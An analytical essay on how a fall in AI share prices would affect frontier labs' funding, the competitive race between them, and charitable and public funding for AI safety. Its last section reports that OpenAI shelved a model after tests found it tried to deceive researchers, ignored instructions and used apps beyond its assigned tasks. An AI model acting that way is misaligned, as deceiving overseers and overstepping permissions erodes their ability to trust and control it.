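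Rising interest rates can't explain the two worst days, because rates fell on both. As investors looked for safety, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November and from 5.04% to 4.93% on 20 November. Lower yields should, by themselves, raise share prices. Between those two days, the yield rose by 0.2 percentage points, which may account for some of the slide in that period. A rise of that size would cut the share price of the company in the earlier example, with 4% growth and a 9% discount rate, by about 4%.

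Investors can also demand a higher return for risk when safe interest rates are falling. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65% on 5 November. For the same company, adding half a percentage point to the discount rate would lower the price by 9%, about as much as Nvidia lost that day. Cutting expected long-run growth by half a point would have the same effect, so a fall of this size could mean that investors had become more pessimistic about AI or just more nervous.

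AI share prices fell during one of the technology's best periods, which included the mathematical breakthroughs. Someone with only a chart of those prices would have concluded that the technology was doing badly. This doesn't prove that investors ignore capability. A mathematical proof earns a lab little money, investors may already have expected rapid progress, and the shares might have fallen further without the breakthroughs.

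### What kind of news prices carry

Share prices are most useful for judging relative winners and costs. The best evidence comes from comparing two groups of companies over a few days, because interest rates and investors' general mood affect both groups and partly cancel out. The rise in the shares of companies exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release and the split between chip makers and chip buyers in January 2025 are both some evidence of which companies investors expected to profit. Treasury yields should better reflect expectations for the whole economy, and they tended to fall around model releases, so the share gains aren't good evidence that investors expected faster growth overall.

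Policy and financing can move share prices much more than a new model does. The Nasdaq-100 lost about $2.3 trillion on 5 November, and the leading explanation concerned permission to build data centres. Setbacks in policy or financing don't change what existing models can do, but they are real reasons for a company to be worth less, and they may eventually slow AI development by limiting the computing power available.

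Share prices do respond to AI capability, but the response is too small to detect from a single release. Borri and colleagues' results imply that the weekly gap in returns between the most and least exposed shares normally varies by about 2.2 percentage points either way. That is more than the 1.7% average gain after a major release, and about a quarter of ordinary weeks would show a gain at least that large. A researcher can detect the effect by averaging 29 releases, but an investor who sees the shares jump after one of them can't tell whether the new model is unusually good.

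An improvement in AI capability can raise or lower a share price, depending on whose model improved and whose shares they are. A better model from one lab can lower the value of its rivals, and a more efficient one can lower the value of its suppliers. People can learn more about a new model's capability by testing it than by watching share prices.

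## What a market fall would do to the labs and their race

A low share price is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving, but it can eventually slow the labs that improve it. A company gets money from its shares only when it sells new ones, so if Anthropic's share price halved tomorrow, its bank balance would stay the same. The fall starts to hurt a lab when it needs to raise more money, or when its staff work out what their shares are now worth.

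### How a fall reaches a lab's budget

When a lab's valuation falls, its existing owners have to give up a larger share of the company to raise the same amount of money. In July OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. If it raised that sum in a single share sale and was worth $1.25 trillion before the sale, the new investors would get 18% of the company. At half that valuation they would get 31%, and at a quarter of it 47%. The existing owners would probably prefer to scale back the company's plans long before giving up that much.

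A market fall also makes borrowing more expensive. The cloud company CoreWeave was paying as much as 13% on new debt in October, according to *Anthropic Will Be The Last AI IPO Of 2026, As Industry Collapses* (McIntyre, 2026). Repaying a $1 billion chip loan in five equal yearly amounts costs $250 million a year at 8% interest and $284 million at 13%. Cloud companies will try to pass the difference on to the labs that rent the chips, except where a contract already fixes the rent.

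When the share price falls, staff who take much of their pay in shares lose part of it. An engineer due 10,000 shares a year receives $1 million at $100 a share but $400,000 at $40. To make up the loss, the lab must hand out another 15,000 shares, which dilutes other shareholders, or pay $600,000 in cash. Anthropic's third-quarter figures imply share-based pay of about $1.1 billion, so replacing half of it with cash would use more than a fifth of that quarter's adjusted profit.

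Labs must still pay for the compute they have committed to, so a lab that is short of money has to find cash quickly. It can move chips from training to serving customers, which earns money this month, while training the next model may earn nothing for a year. It can also sell advertising, raise prices or release a model sooner. But Egan and colleagues found that customers tend to switch when a better model comes out, so a lab that cuts training to survive may lose its customers the following year.

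If that isn't enough, a richer company may step in, and suppliers have a particular reason to. Suppose a lab owes a cloud company $20 billion in rent, and the best replacement tenants would pay $12 billion for the same chips. If an investment would save the whole contract, the cloud company gains by investing anything up to $8 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to labs in which they own shares. A supplier could therefore start by letting a lab pay late and eventually take it over.

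### A few months or several years

How much of this happens depends mostly on how long investors stay away. Anthropic could wait years for them to return. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, and Basu and Berkowitz (2026) estimated in *The AI industry's week from hell* that the share sales would add roughly $85 billion at the price first proposed, for a total of about $217 billion. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate and costs other than computing didn't change, Anthropic could pay its committed computing bills for nearly four years without new money. If revenue halved at once, it could pay them for about two and a half years.

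OpenAI has much less time. On 6 November, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that it had raised $11 billion in the first part of its latest funding round. That is almost exactly its adjusted operating loss for one quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, puts that quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion, presumably before adjustments. OpenAI may have considerably longer than these figures suggest, because it also has money from earlier rounds and its operating loss differs from the cash it spends. Still, it plans to keep spending more than it earns until 2030, and it can't do that if investors stay away for several years.

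Google DeepMind doesn't need to sell shares. Its parent, Alphabet, funds it with profits from businesses such as advertising, so a market fall would affect it only if those profits dropped or Alphabet's managers decided to cut its funding. A rich parent company can fund a loss-making project for years, as Meta did with virtual reality. But Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so a crash that ruined other labs would cost Alphabet money.

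| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Customers, and cash already raised | Customers and new investors | Alphabet's profits |
| Investors stay away for six months | Little change | Smaller plans or expensive borrowing | Little change |
| Investors stay away for three years | Serious trouble if sales fall | Large cuts, a rescue or a sale | Depends on Alphabet's other businesses |

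### Research spending around 2000

The dot-com boom gives some evidence of how much research depends on selling shares. In *Financing innovation and growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) studied American high-technology companies, which paid for research and development mostly from their own cash flow and from new shares. Both sources can dry up quickly. At young companies, but not mature ones, research spending rose and fell with the money available. This effect was large enough that the supply of finance could explain most of the increase in American research spending in the 1990s. When the Nasdaq collapsed, young companies could sell far fewer shares, and research spending fell.

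Good business prospects could produce the same pattern, since a company with a promising product can sell shares more easily and has more reason to do research. The mature companies help to separate the two explanations, because better prospects for technology should have raised their research spending too, while easier share sales made little difference to them because they had enough money of their own. On this evidence, OpenAI's research should be much more sensitive to a market fall than Google's.

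Loans can't easily replace the lost share sales. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen compared countries and found that better access to credit had a modest effect on investment in fixed assets and none on research. A lender can seize a building if a borrower fails to pay, but half-finished research is worth little to anyone else. AI research is more exposed to credit because training uses chips and data centres that other companies have bought partly with loans. A credit squeeze could therefore slow AI research more than it would have slowed a software company in 2000.

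### What going public does to research

A market fall may also keep labs private for longer, which affects the research they do. Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because something is wrong with them, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq during the weeks when banks were collecting orders for the shares. A fall in those weeks makes some companies cancel but has little to do with the quality of their research. Nearly a third of all IPOs abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000 (Stanford GSB, 2013).

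*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* found that the average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after an IPO. Companies that stayed private showed no such fall. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after an IPO, and the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48%. The number of patents didn't change, which suggests that companies moved to more conventional projects. They also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so the quality of innovation may have fallen less across the whole company than in its original research team.

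If Anthropic follows this pattern, it will have more money but do less unusual research. OpenAI, which has postponed its own IPO, would do more of it but have less money. I don't expect the 40% figure to apply to them, though, because leading labs compete mainly through models and trade secrets, and most of the companies in Bernstein's study were far smaller.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

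If money runs short for long enough, some labs will merge or close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that helps to judge whether fewer labs would make the race safer. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

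A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more a team's capability matters relative to the risk it takes. When μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by taking more risk.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose safety s, cutting it by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it now faces extra risk in those cases, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

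s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With three teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of two-thirds, so the risk of disaster is about 33%. With five teams, the risk rises to 60%. Adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

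| Risk of disaster | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, teams know nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| μ = 1, teams know their own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| μ = 1, teams know everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| μ = 4, teams know nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 4, teams know their own capability | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| μ = 4, teams know everyone's | 12% | 17% | 27% |

Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, but when μ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 3.1% to 4.7%. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is more likely to be weak when there are fewer teams.

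The leader can be careful without losing the race only if it is well ahead, so it matters how much it knows about its rivals. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. Labs can test one another's released models, so their situation is probably closer to this case than to complete ignorance.

Under the same rule, the risk depends on which labs merge. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's 0.4 lead gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk. If the leader buys the second lab, its lead over the remaining one is at least 0.8, and it can take full precautions. If the two weaker labs merge and reach 2.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%. A funding shortage that weakens only the leader would have a similar effect.

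### Whether fewer labs would race less

In most of the more recent models, extra competitors make a race riskier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs' progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

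| | Time to complete the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| All labs follow one common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% risk are assumptions from another group's scenario, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves. Losing one of three labs helps, but far less than an agreement that binds all of them. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less than it does. By that reasoning, a funding shortage at OpenAI alone would slow the race much less than a shortage at every lab.

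Even a large cut in research may cause only a short delay. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that labs spend on making models more capable delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because their total computing power keeps doubling every six months. A long funding closure would presumably slow that growth too. If that growth stopped completely at the start, Gan's equation gives about 32 months with the research share unchanged, and 45 months if the share were also halved.

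Less money can also make labs less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding companies increases both speed and risk. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but when there are few companies it also lowers the risk, because each company can do more safety work. In a race between two or three labs, a funding shortage could therefore delay powerful AI and make it more dangerous when it arrives.

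People in an experiment also took more risks when they were behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which earned more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback. Players also chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so. But both of the study's planned hypotheses failed, and these results come from a later search through the data. The effect of being behind also seems to disappear, or even reverse, among players who had just made an unsafe move. The experiment is weak evidence about how a lab with a board, lawyers and customers would behave.

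All of these results depend on a prize for arriving first. Lawfare disputes this, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new methods, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep an early leader ahead. If so, labs gain less from speed than the models assume, although they may still race if they believe the prize exists.

The 2013 model has two further problems here. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that earlier race models treat capability as given, whereas real labs buy much of it as computing power. A market fall would change how much they can buy. The paper also cites later work in which making labs' capabilities public usually lowers the risk, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

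### Cheap computing, governments and Chinese labs

A crash could leave many data centres short of tenants. If rents then halved, a lab could train the same model with half as much money. But a lab with long contracts would keep paying the old price, while a newcomer could rent the same chips for less. A crash could therefore remove some of today's labs and make it easier to start others.

Jensen and colleagues work out when cheaper computing makes a race between identical labs more dangerous. Suppose each lab doubles the computing it uses for both performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by:

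2^(α − θβ)

Here α is how strongly safety improves with computing, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16%. If θ is 0.5 instead, they rise by 19%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier AI, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Governments might also replace some of the lost money. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government with that view has a reason to support a failing lab by lending it money, placing large orders or buying its shares.

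The effect on safety would depend on who gets the support and how much. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a small subsidy to one lab can increase the danger by making the race closer. A very large subsidy reduces the danger, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend its subsidised computing on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider another option, a public project that puts safety before speed and encourages private labs to be more cautious (UChicago Harris, 2026).

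Chinese open-weight developers make an American crash less likely to end the race. Alibaba, for example, can pay for AI from its other businesses, and DeepSeek has shown that a strong model can need fewer chips than investors expected. These developers would also have any methods American labs had already published. But if they learn a lot from the leading American models, a slowdown in America would leave them with less to copy, so they might catch up without improving any faster.

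### What funders did in late 2026

Investors became choosier about AI this autumn but kept funding it. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its target to up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had extended the deadline for investors to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. OpenAI has moved its IPO to the first half of 2027.

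Companies that build and finance data centres also had trouble. Shares in Elice, a Korean data centre company, fell 33% when they began trading in October. The Japanese investor SoftBank wrote $3.7 billion off the value of American data centre equipment. Basu and Berkowitz reported that lenders had grown wary of financing more. Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion in market value in the week that Anthropic went public, according to Lang and Goldfarb's *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street* (2026).

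Anthropic nevertheless raised more than it had planned, and two weeks later its shares were more than 40% above the IPO price. An investor in both labs told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO, which suggests some money moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such a shift would affect which lab leads the race more than how fast the race goes.

These events cover only about three months, and reports of a collapse already look wrong. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, a scenario analysis from July, raised its estimated chance of a crash from 15% to 30%, then lowered it to 25% because a few weeks of evidence did not justify the increase. OpenAI's IPO should be a better test of whether a lab with large losses can still raise money.

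## What a market fall would do to safety spending

AI safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, finding ways to control them and working out how governments could regulate them. Labs do some of it themselves, and charities and governments pay for much of the rest. A market fall could reduce the money available to labs and charities at the same time, because many of the charities' donors own shares in AI companies.

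### Who pays for safety work now

Outsiders have no reliable figure for what the leading labs spend on safety, partly because it is hard to say what counts. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons may also make it a better assistant, and the computing bill doesn't separate safety work from product work.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI smarter than people. According to press reports, the team never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Investors were eager to fund OpenAI at the time, so a lab with plenty of money won't necessarily spend it on safety.

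Charitable spending is easier to see. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
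| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |
| Nine others | about $62 million | about $338 million | Various |

The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. The true total is probably lower, because some of these funders fund one another and Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. Even $1.85 billion would have paid for only about 17 days of Anthropic's computing last quarter.

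Public funding partly depends on the same companies. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of over £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The American government's AI Forge programme offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on controlling and understanding AI.

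### How a fall could make AI safer

A lab that expects a rival to release a better model next month has a strong reason to finish its tests quickly. If a shortage of money delays the rival by three months, the lab can test for longer without losing customers. But if the lab is also short of money and urgently needs sales, it may release its model sooner.

A slowdown would also give governments more time to regulate AI. Suppose a very dangerous kind of model is three years away and regulators need four years to write and enforce rules for it. An 18-month delay would let them finish six months before the model arrives. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* predicts that a crash would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In the same article, the historian Margaret O'Mara points out that President Franklin Roosevelt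 introduced lasting financial regulation after the Great Depression.

Roosevelt's financial rules dealt with the kind of harm the 1929 crash had exposed. A crash in AI shares would expose hidden debts and misleading accounts, so the first new laws might protect investors and do little about dangerous models.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the biggest benefit would be extra time. If AI companies are in a bubble, it argues, large language models aren't a quick route to AGI, so researchers have longer to prepare and can use today's models to help them. This doesn't follow if the shares fall for another reason. Competition could destroy the labs' profits, or lenders could stop funding data centres, while the models kept improving. This autumn's sell-off was at least partly due to reasons like these.

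### Why safety work could suffer first

In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht expects AI progress to survive a crash but fears for AI policy. Many experts on advanced AI earned policymakers' trust by correctly predicting that it would improve faster than most people thought. A crash would seem to prove them wrong even if the technology kept improving. Leicht thinks measures against catastrophic risks are especially vulnerable because neither American party naturally supports them. He advises their supporters to stay quiet after a crash until interest returns, but that could waste the time a crash gives regulators.

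The LessWrong essay also predicts that many funders and journalists would lose interest, and that talented young people would choose other careers. It suggests that safety researchers work more closely with people who study AI's present harms, such as manipulative chatbots, since those harms would still be visible after a crash.

Research with no early return is the easiest for a lab to postpone. A team that makes a model cheaper to run can show the savings within weeks, while a team studying whether models hide their aims may have nothing to sell for years. If that second team prevents a disaster, nobody will see that it did.

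Technology companies cut some safety spending after the Nasdaq fell by about a third in 2022. According to Android Authority, Google and Microsoft cut jobs in their trust and safety teams, and Microsoft reportedly laid off an entire team that guided ethical AI development. Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at about the same time. But it kept other staff working on responsible AI, and trust and safety teams mostly deal with the misuse of existing products, so these cuts are only a rough guide to whether labs would cut research on controlling future models.

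A market fall could also hurt safety spending before it brings the benefit of slower AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth in computing power, so if companies cut spending on data centres now, AI might not slow down for a couple of years. He adds that the growing use of debt makes such a cut more likely.

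Donors and politicians, by contrast, can change their plans within weeks. For the first year or two after a crash, AI could therefore keep improving at nearly the same pace while safety work had less money and less political support. A short market fall seems more likely to harm safety than to help it. A long one might give researchers and regulators useful time, provided that enough of them were still working on the problem.

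### What airlines and factories did when money was short

Other industries offer better evidence on what companies do to safety when they are short of money. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. In a 1990 paper, she found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly among the smaller ones. An airline losing money may put off maintenance or training. But bad managers could also make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe, so the pattern doesn't prove that a lack of money causes accidents.

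Accidents are also too rare for researchers to measure such effects precisely. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and has two accidents. If a shortage of money raises the risk by 10%, the airline will have one extra accident every five years on average, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Researchers therefore have to combine data from many airlines over decades, but there are only a few leading AI labs.

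*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, covers far more incidents, using injury records from individual American workplaces. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. They rose after a company's cash flow unexpectedly dropped and fell after it unexpectedly increased. This is stronger evidence that money affects safety, because a windfall gives a company more cash without giving it better managers.

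They also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less. Cutting safety spending was therefore bad for shareholders too, yet companies short of cash seem to have done it anyway. A lab that believes safety spending is profitable in the long run may still cut it if it has bills due next month.

AI differs from these industries partly because some safety work makes its products easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A lab in financial trouble would probably keep funding work like this, along with security and efforts to prevent embarrassing mistakes, because customers notice the results. They are much less likely to notice a cut in research on models that don't exist yet.

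Airline accidents and workplace injuries mostly hurt a company's own customers and employees, who can sue, leave or demand higher pay. An AI disaster could hurt millions of people who had never dealt with the lab responsible, and it could cost more than the lab could pay, so the lab has less financial reason to prevent it.

Rose's finding about small airlines suggests that safety budgets are more vulnerable at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent. But OpenAI already loses about $11 billion a quarter, so if losses alone made labs careless, the carelessness would have started before any crash. The pressure on safety budgets probably depends more on whether investors will keep covering the losses.

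### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has become America's largest charity by assets. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

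The OpenAI Foundation wants part of its money to pay for independent tests of AI models, stronger industry standards and basic safety research. It gave away only about $41 million in 2025. In the past eight months it has approved grants totalling $1 billion and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation's larger commitment, to spend $25 billion, has no time frame.

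Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to spend $250 million on AI safety this year, about 0.15% of its assets. If those assets halved, they would still cover the same spending for more than 300 years. But the foundation can't pay researchers in OpenAI shares, so it needs buyers for them. If a market fall kept OpenAI from going public and scared off private buyers, the foundation could be short of cash even with tens of billions of dollars in shares.

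Anthropic's charitable plans also depend on the value of its shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three parts of these plans. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its staff have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity, and the company matches these pledges in shares, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their own shares. The table shows what these shares are worth at three prices.

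| | IPO price, $83 | 3 December, $118.86 | Half the 3 December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $101 billion | $50 billion |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | $95 billion | $48 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| Total | $249 billion | $356 billion | $178 billion |

The pledges by Anthropic's founders were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month later, they were worth 40% more at the IPO price. If the December price halved, the pledges would be worth about what they were in October.

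A fall could also prevent the Public Benefit Fund from growing. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, reportedly the IPO price. The first increase would come at about $124.50 a share, just above the price in early December.

Most of this money isn't available yet. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and that charities aren't counting on an immediate windfall. The founders may have to wait until November 2027. Their pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

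The money also doesn't have to go to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for some of it. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If safety work got 5% of that, its charitable funding would double.

Other large safety donors have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first big funding round in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charity now called Macroscopic. Manifund lists all four, or foundations they fund, among today's main sources of safety funding. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of their Anthropic shares these investors have sold or given away, but the 13 names clearly represent fewer than 13 independent fortunes.

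### When the shares behind a grant budget halve

Suppose a foundation has $8 billion of AI shares and $2 billion of government bonds. It gives away 5% of its assets each year and has already promised $250 million a year to existing projects. If its AI shares halve, its annual giving falls from $500 million to $300 million, and the amount left for new projects falls from $250 million to $50 million.

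| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Bonds | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly grants, at 5% | $500 million | $300 million |
| Already promised | $250 million | $250 million |
| Left for new projects | $250 million | $50 million |

The foundation's total grants fall by 40%, but its money for new projects falls by 80%. Established organisations might hardly notice in the first year, but someone with a good idea for a new one would struggle to get funding. If the foundation had moved half of its AI shares into bonds beforehand, it would have $150 million left for new projects. Without the bonds, it could still give $500 million a year, but it would be spending more than 8% of its remaining assets and selling shares at a low price.

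Some safety charities lost expected funding in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The Future Fund, a charity backed by FTX, had made more than $130 million of grants and investments by the middle of that year. After the collapse in November, the fund's staff resigned, and some organisations never received money they had planned to spend. FTX failed because of fraud, so its donors' money disappeared more completely than it would in an ordinary market fall. But new organisations that hire staff this winter in the hope of Anthropic money would be taking a similar risk.

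Some donors keep AI shares deliberately, a strategy they call "mission hedging". They expect to be rich if AI advances quickly, when safety work is most urgent, and accept having less money if it stalls because they would also have less to worry about. This works only if AI shares rise when AI becomes more dangerous. This autumn's sell-off showed that they don't always, so donors could have less money when safety work is most urgent.

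Owning AI shares also gives a donor a financial reason to oppose rules that would lower the shares' price. Coefficient Giving normally gives the Against Malaria Foundation the stakes it gets from investing in AI companies, so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to distribute about $100 million this year, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Its budget may still fall in a crash, since its donors could own shares in those companies, but it depends less directly on any one lab.

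### What could protect safety work

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it hard for shareholders to sue a board over profit lost by putting safety first, but it does little to stop a board from cutting safety spending. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and courts usually accept a decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in it.

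Anthropic has an extra safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company said in 2023 that the trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose most of its directors. A falling share price therefore wouldn't make the trustees poorer. But they don't set the company's budget, and they can't supply money it doesn't have. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and investors might demand such a change as a condition of rescuing the company.

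The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controls the business. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, a safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The terms also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety questions, which is a stronger duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have. But the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company, so a decision that lowers OpenAI's value also reduces what the nonprofit can give away.

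The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of global annual sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A lab can't legally drop this work when money is short, but it could cut more ambitious safety research that the law doesn't require.

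None of these protections guarantees a minimum safety budget. A lab could create one by setting money aside while it can raise money easily. If it spent a hypothetical $500 million a year on safety research, a three-year reserve would be $1.5 billion, or about 1% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held before its IPO.

Customer demand helps protect spending on safety work that customers can see. For example, a bank won't let an AI agent handle payments if the agent ignores instructions. But other safety measures drive customers away. Anthropic estimates that the customers it found breaking its usage policies had brought in roughly $2 billion over nine months. In a slump, companies would be tempted to raise sales by looking less carefully for such customers.

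### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its safety tests. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

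This is evidence that safety tests can delay a valuable product at a lab that is losing money. OpenAI was also trying to raise $30 billion that month, so it had a reason to want an impressive release. Assuming the model would have raised sales by 10%, each month of delay cost OpenAI about $400 million in sales.

But several things made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Technology shares were close to a record high, and by November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model lied and used apps without permission, which would also have bothered business customers. The choice would be harder if customers loved a model and only OpenAI's safety researchers distrusted it, especially if the company were a few months from running out of cash.
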